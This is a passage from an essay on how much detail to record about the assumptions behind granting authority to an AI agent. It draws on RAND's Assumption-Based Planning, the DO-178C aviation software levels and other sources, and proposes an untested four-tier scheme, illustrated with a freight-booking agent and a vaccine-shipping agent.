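Assumption-Based Planning, the RAND method, keeps a shorter list, limited to assumptions that are both load-bearing and vulnerable. An assumption is vulnerable if some plausible event could make it false before the plan ends. The freight insurance meets both conditions because the policy comes up for renewal in the seventh week. If the insurer had guaranteed the same terms for another year, the manager could probably have left it out of a three-month grant.

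People find it hard to imagine such events, so Dewar and colleagues asked 16 Army officers and analysts to pretend that they had slept for 30 years and now had to guess how the Army should operate. Before guessing, each could ask ten yes-or-no questions about the new world. The questions showed which changes they thought possible and important. The researchers compared these changes with the 23 assumptions they had found in the Army's draft doctrine, and chose four for closer study.

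A shorter version might suit the freight firm. The manager could ask a colleague to imagine returning from three months' leave and having to approve a booking after asking only a few yes-or-no questions. An obvious one would be "Is the cargo still insured?" Nobody seems to have tried this exercise with an AI agent.

Each assumption that survives gets a signpost, which RAND's researchers want to be unambiguous and hard to fake. They admit that some assumptions don't allow this. If a plan assumes that the United States will remain the world's policeman, even seven United Nations interventions in a row wouldn't clearly refute it. The freight manager has an easier job, because a carrier is either on the insurer's list or not.

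The planners also look for actions to take now. A "shaping action" helps keep the assumption true, and a "hedging action" prepares for its failure. The manager could ask the insurer for a month's notice of any change and agree prices in advance with two listed carriers, and either step might do more good than adding another row.

If the list is still too long, Dewar and colleagues would cut the entries with the lowest risk, which they define roughly as importance multiplied by the probability of failure. Leveson would object to using the probability. Dewar and colleagues partly protect against bad estimates by having planners list everything that could threaten the plan and letting only the organisation's leaders, or planners acting with their authority, shorten the list. If the agent drafts the freight record, it should likewise show the manager what it left out.

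Evidence for the method comes mostly from its inventors. Dewar writes that a typical application uncovers one or two hidden assumptions that are load-bearing and vulnerable. In late 2000 his team told a manufacturer's head of planning that the company seemed to be counting on the economic boom to continue. He was surprised and agreed to consider a downturn, but the market fell before the company had finished. An outsider can therefore find such an assumption, though finding this one did little to protect the company.

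American joint doctrine is stricter and says planners should use an assumption only if they can't continue planning without it. Marshall quotes the doctrine's distinction between an assumption and a fact, which is information "known to be true". The test is sensible because an assumption is a guess that stands in for a missing fact. Planners who don't need the fact have no reason to guess, and a plan with fewer guesses can go wrong in fewer ways.

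But the test can only catch gaps that the planners know about. The freight manager never felt that she was guessing about the insurance and would have called it a fact. RAND's researchers anticipated this problem and deliberately left certainty out of their definition of an assumption. They point out that "The Iraqi army has 3,304 tanks" sounds like a fact, but somebody estimated the number indirectly. The doctrine's test is therefore useful for shortening a list of known uncertainties, but it is a poor way to draw up the list.

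### Writing only what later readers need

Another way to choose the level of detail is by what readers will use the record for. *The Value of Design Rationale Information* (Falessi, Briand and colleagues, 2013) applied this idea to records of why software designers made their decisions. A full record includes the assumptions behind each decision, the related requirements and much else. Companies seldom keep one because it takes too much effort to write, maintain and read.

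In two controlled experiments with 75 master's students, the researchers found, as they had expected, that the value of a recorded item depended on both the kind of information and the later task. If designers had recorded only the items that readers needed at least half of the time, the record would have been about half as long.

That would be a large saving, but students doing set exercises may need different information from engineers who maintain a system for years. The cut-off is also dangerous for an assumption record, because the most valuable entry may be one that nobody needs for years, like the reason for leaving Ariane's horizontal bias unprotected.

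The freight agent needs the premise, a tripwire that shows when the premise has failed, and the action to take next. The next manager needs the reason for the $5,000 limit. Dates, names and version numbers are mainly useful to an auditor, and software can add them without taking up the manager's time.

### Writing little and correcting later

Many programmers would write far less. An essay from the technical book publisher O'Reilly describes an argument its writer keeps hearing about coding agents. On this view, detailed specifications are left over from when writing code was slow, and it is now quicker to give the agent a rough goal and fix what comes back.

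There is a good case for this. People often find it easier to judge a finished result than to describe one in advance, and REVOIR worked well with fewer questions when users could correct it. Most importantly, being able to undo an action protects against premises that nobody listed. Such premises caused most of the failures in Ostacchini's trial, and a longer form might miss them too.

Correction only works, though, if somebody notices the mistake in time. Some actions also look reversible but aren't. An agent can delete a sent email from its outbox, but the customer has still read it.

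The O'Reilly essay disputes that rough prompts are cheap. After the first result, somebody has to review it, explain what was wrong, run the tests again and look for the next gap. A written test takes effort once and then checks the same condition every time. The essay concludes that the lowest total cost usually lies between a bare prompt and a full specification, and that the right amount depends on the work:

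- For a small, well-defined task, a goal, a few examples, some limits and a way to tell when the work is finished are usually enough.
- Routine work with predictable results, such as converting data from one format to another, deserves more, because tests are easy to write.
- Exploratory work needs boundaries, but describing the result too closely would defeat the purpose.
- Chains of agents need the most, because the second agent treats the first one's misreading as true and builds on it.

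The essay reports one practitioner's judgement and gives no measurements. It also sorts tasks by kind and says little about what is at stake. For example, writing a script to delete old customer files is a small, well-defined task, but if the programmer is wrong about which files are old, the firm may permanently lose files it meant to keep.

Its warning about long specifications also applies to assumption records. Teams pile up old plans, examples and design documents, and an agent can't tell which of them still apply. It may try to obey both the old and new versions. If insurance covers all substitute carriers in one part of the freight record and only listed ones in another, the agent could follow either. Each row therefore needs an expiry date, and an updated row should replace the old one in the record the agent reads, with the history stored elsewhere.

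### How aviation grades its software

Regulators of aircraft software vary the amount of detail they require. DO-178C, a standard that the American aviation body RTCA published in 2011, has five levels. The level determines how many objectives developers must meet, such as tracing every requirement to a test, and how many of these must be verified by someone other than the original developer.

| Level | Worst effect if the software goes wrong | Objectives | Objectives needing independent verification |
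|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: typically many deaths and the loss of the aircraft | 71 | 30 |
| B | Hazardous: for example, serious or fatal injuries to a few people on board | 69 | 18 |
| C | Major: much smaller safety margins or a much heavier workload for the crew | 62 | 5 |
| D | Minor: slightly smaller safety margins or a slightly heavier workload | 26 | 2 |
| E | None | 0 | 0 |

A safety assessment of the whole aircraft system determines the level, based on what would happen if the software failed rather than on how confident the programmers are in their code. If a program could contribute to several kinds of failure, the worst one sets the level. Nobody has to estimate the chance of a bug, so on this point the standard is consistent with Leveson's view.

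The demands also grow unevenly. The largest jump in the number of objectives comes between levels D and C. Level A adds only two objectives to level B's, but 12 more objectives need independent verification. At the top of the scale, then, developers mostly do the same work and other people check more of it. The tests also become stricter. At level C they must run every statement in the program, and at level A they must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself.

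A level D program may share a computer with a level A program only if the developers can show that it can't disturb the level A program. Otherwise, both must meet level A. This prevents a team from labelling part of a critical system as minor just to avoid work.

DO-178C is a good model for deciding who sets the level and on what grounds. It is weaker evidence that setting a level this way leads to the right amount of paperwork, since researchers have found little compelling evidence that detailed technical standards work. Aircraft software also changes slowly, through a controlled process, while a manager can give an agent a new tool in a minute.

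### Four tiers for a grant of authority

The scheme below combines these approaches. It does not appear in any of them, and nobody has tested it. The idea that the worst plausible loss should set the amount of work comes from aviation. The short list comes from RAND, the action fixed in advance comes from Leveson, and the preference for undoing mistakes wherever possible comes from the programmers.

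| Tier | When it fits | Who writes | Who confirms | What triggers a review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No record | Any mistake is small and easy to undo | Nobody | Nobody | The agent gains the power to do something it can't undo |
| Draft shown afterwards | Single mistakes are cheap, but a pattern of them could matter | The agent, in a few lines beside a summary of its work | Nobody, though the principal can correct it | A correction, or a new kind of task |
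| Three to five load-bearing assumptions with tripwires | A mistake would hurt the principal, who could recover from it | The agent, after the principal has answered one question | The principal, and for each row the person who knows | A tripwire, an expiry date, or any change in the limit or the job |
| Full register with an independent reader | A mistake could injure people or ruin the principal | The principal, with the people who do the work | A reader who can refuse the grant | All of these, a fixed date, and any serious incident or near miss |

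The tier should depend on the largest loss the agent could cause before someone noticed and could stop it, if the principal's assumptions were false. In the original freight grant, the agent might book four containers on unlisted carriers before anyone reacted. Going by its spending limit, it could lose $20,000, but each container holds $40,000 of machine parts, so without insurance the firm could lose $160,000 of cargo.

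A milder grant lets the agent reserve space only where the firm can cancel for free within 24 hours, and the manager looks through the reservations every morning. This belongs in the second tier. The agent might note, "I assumed that speed matters more than price for all customers." The manager can ignore the note or correct it, and her silence doesn't count as approval. Finance shouldn't relax any check because the note exists. An agent that only reports delays and books nothing could work without a record.

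The original grant belongs in the third tier. Before the agent shows its draft, it asks the manager for the most she could lose on one bad booking, and why. She then confirms every row except insurance, which finance confirms because it has the policy. Each row gives the agent a safe action if nobody answers, such as using only listed carriers. She can use the cost-benefit rule for a single row to choose between candidate rows. The limit of five rows is a judgement with no experiment behind it. It is close to the four assumptions that RAND carried forward, but far below the 14 warning signs that the water plant adopted. An agent could easily check 14 rows, but the limit is meant to protect the attention of the person who has to confirm them.

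The vaccine grant needs the full register, including assumptions about the firm's own safeguards, for example that somebody reads the temperature alarms at night. The people who pack and track the vaccines should help write it. The register's reader shouldn't work for the manager who wants the shipments to leave, and has to open some of the evidence, such as the insurance policy, instead of relying on a summary. QinetiQ was independent of the Nimrod's manufacturer but signed without reading. The firm can test its own reader by occasionally planting an error. The reader should also ask whether a ban or a change of route would make some rows unnecessary.

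As an invented example of how much time this might take, suppose a firm has 100 grants. Sixty need no record, 25 get a draft that takes three minutes to read, 12 get a short record that takes an hour, and three get a full register that takes 12 hours, including the reader's time. The total is about 49 hours, of which 36 go to the three most dangerous grants. A short record for every grant would take 100 hours, and a full register for each would take 1,200.

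### Misjudged, growing and divided grants

A manager has to choose a tier before she writes the record, but the stakes may depend on a premise she hasn't noticed. If she thinks the cargo is insured, the freight grant seems to risk a few thousand dollars. It is easier to count what the agent can damage than to list the premises that keep it safe, so the firm could set the tier by the value of the cargo, whatever the manager believes about insurance. It could do the same for access to customer data or live systems. Somebody outside the manager's team should classify any new kind of grant, and if nobody can describe a grant's worst case, it should start one tier higher.

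This will put some safe grants in too high a tier. A firm with excellent insurance would spend an hour on a record it hardly needs. An hour is tolerable in the third tier, but a fourth-tier record takes 12 hours, and people will resent that. The firm should let a manager argue for a lower tier if she shows evidence, such as its insurance policy.

Stakes can also grow after the grant. The manager may start shipping more expensive parts, or the agent may begin to pass its bookings to another agent that pays the carriers. The record should therefore contain the figure that put the grant in its tier. If the agent finds that the cargo it has at risk is worth more than, say, $200,000, it should stop booking until someone has reviewed the tier.

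The manager will be tempted to raise that figure when it gets in her way. Leveson writes that before the 1984 chemical disaster at Bhopal, the plant turned off the refrigeration that kept a toxic chemical cool and raised the temperature at which the alarm would sound, which removed any chance of an early warning. Anyone may tighten a tripwire, but somebody who doesn't depend on the agent's bookings should have to approve loosening one. Leveson similarly suggests that an organisation independent of the project's managers may have to do the monitoring.

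Principals may also divide a grant to stay in a low tier. In the example above, a full register takes 11 hours more than a short record, so a busy manager has a reason to replace one vaccine agent with six, each handling a single container at a time. People do the same with other thresholds. American banks must report cash deposits above $10,000, and splitting a deposit to avoid the report is a crime. That offence depends on intent, which would be hard to prove against a manager who says that six agents are more convenient.

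Aviation's rule for shared computers suggests a better test. Two grants should count as one if a single false premise could harm both. Six agents that rely on the same cold store or insurer would then share a tier, whatever the manager intended. But grants in the lowest tiers have no list of premises to compare, so the firm would have to group them by visible links, such as a shared supplier, budget, customer or policy, and it would miss some connections.

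Small grants can add up to a large risk even when everyone is honest. Suppose 30 managers each have an agent with two containers of machine parts at sea, all covered by the same policy. Each manager has $80,000 at risk, but the firm has $2.4 million. Finance could maintain one insurance row that all 30 agents check before booking. With separate rows, 30 people would have to keep them up to date, and each might assume that another had called the insurer. A shared row would save time and make the people who receive the insurer's letters responsible for the premise. But one mistake by finance would then mislead every agent at once, much as one design error shut down both of Ariane's guidance units. The shared row should therefore have an independent reader, even though none of the 30 grants would need one.
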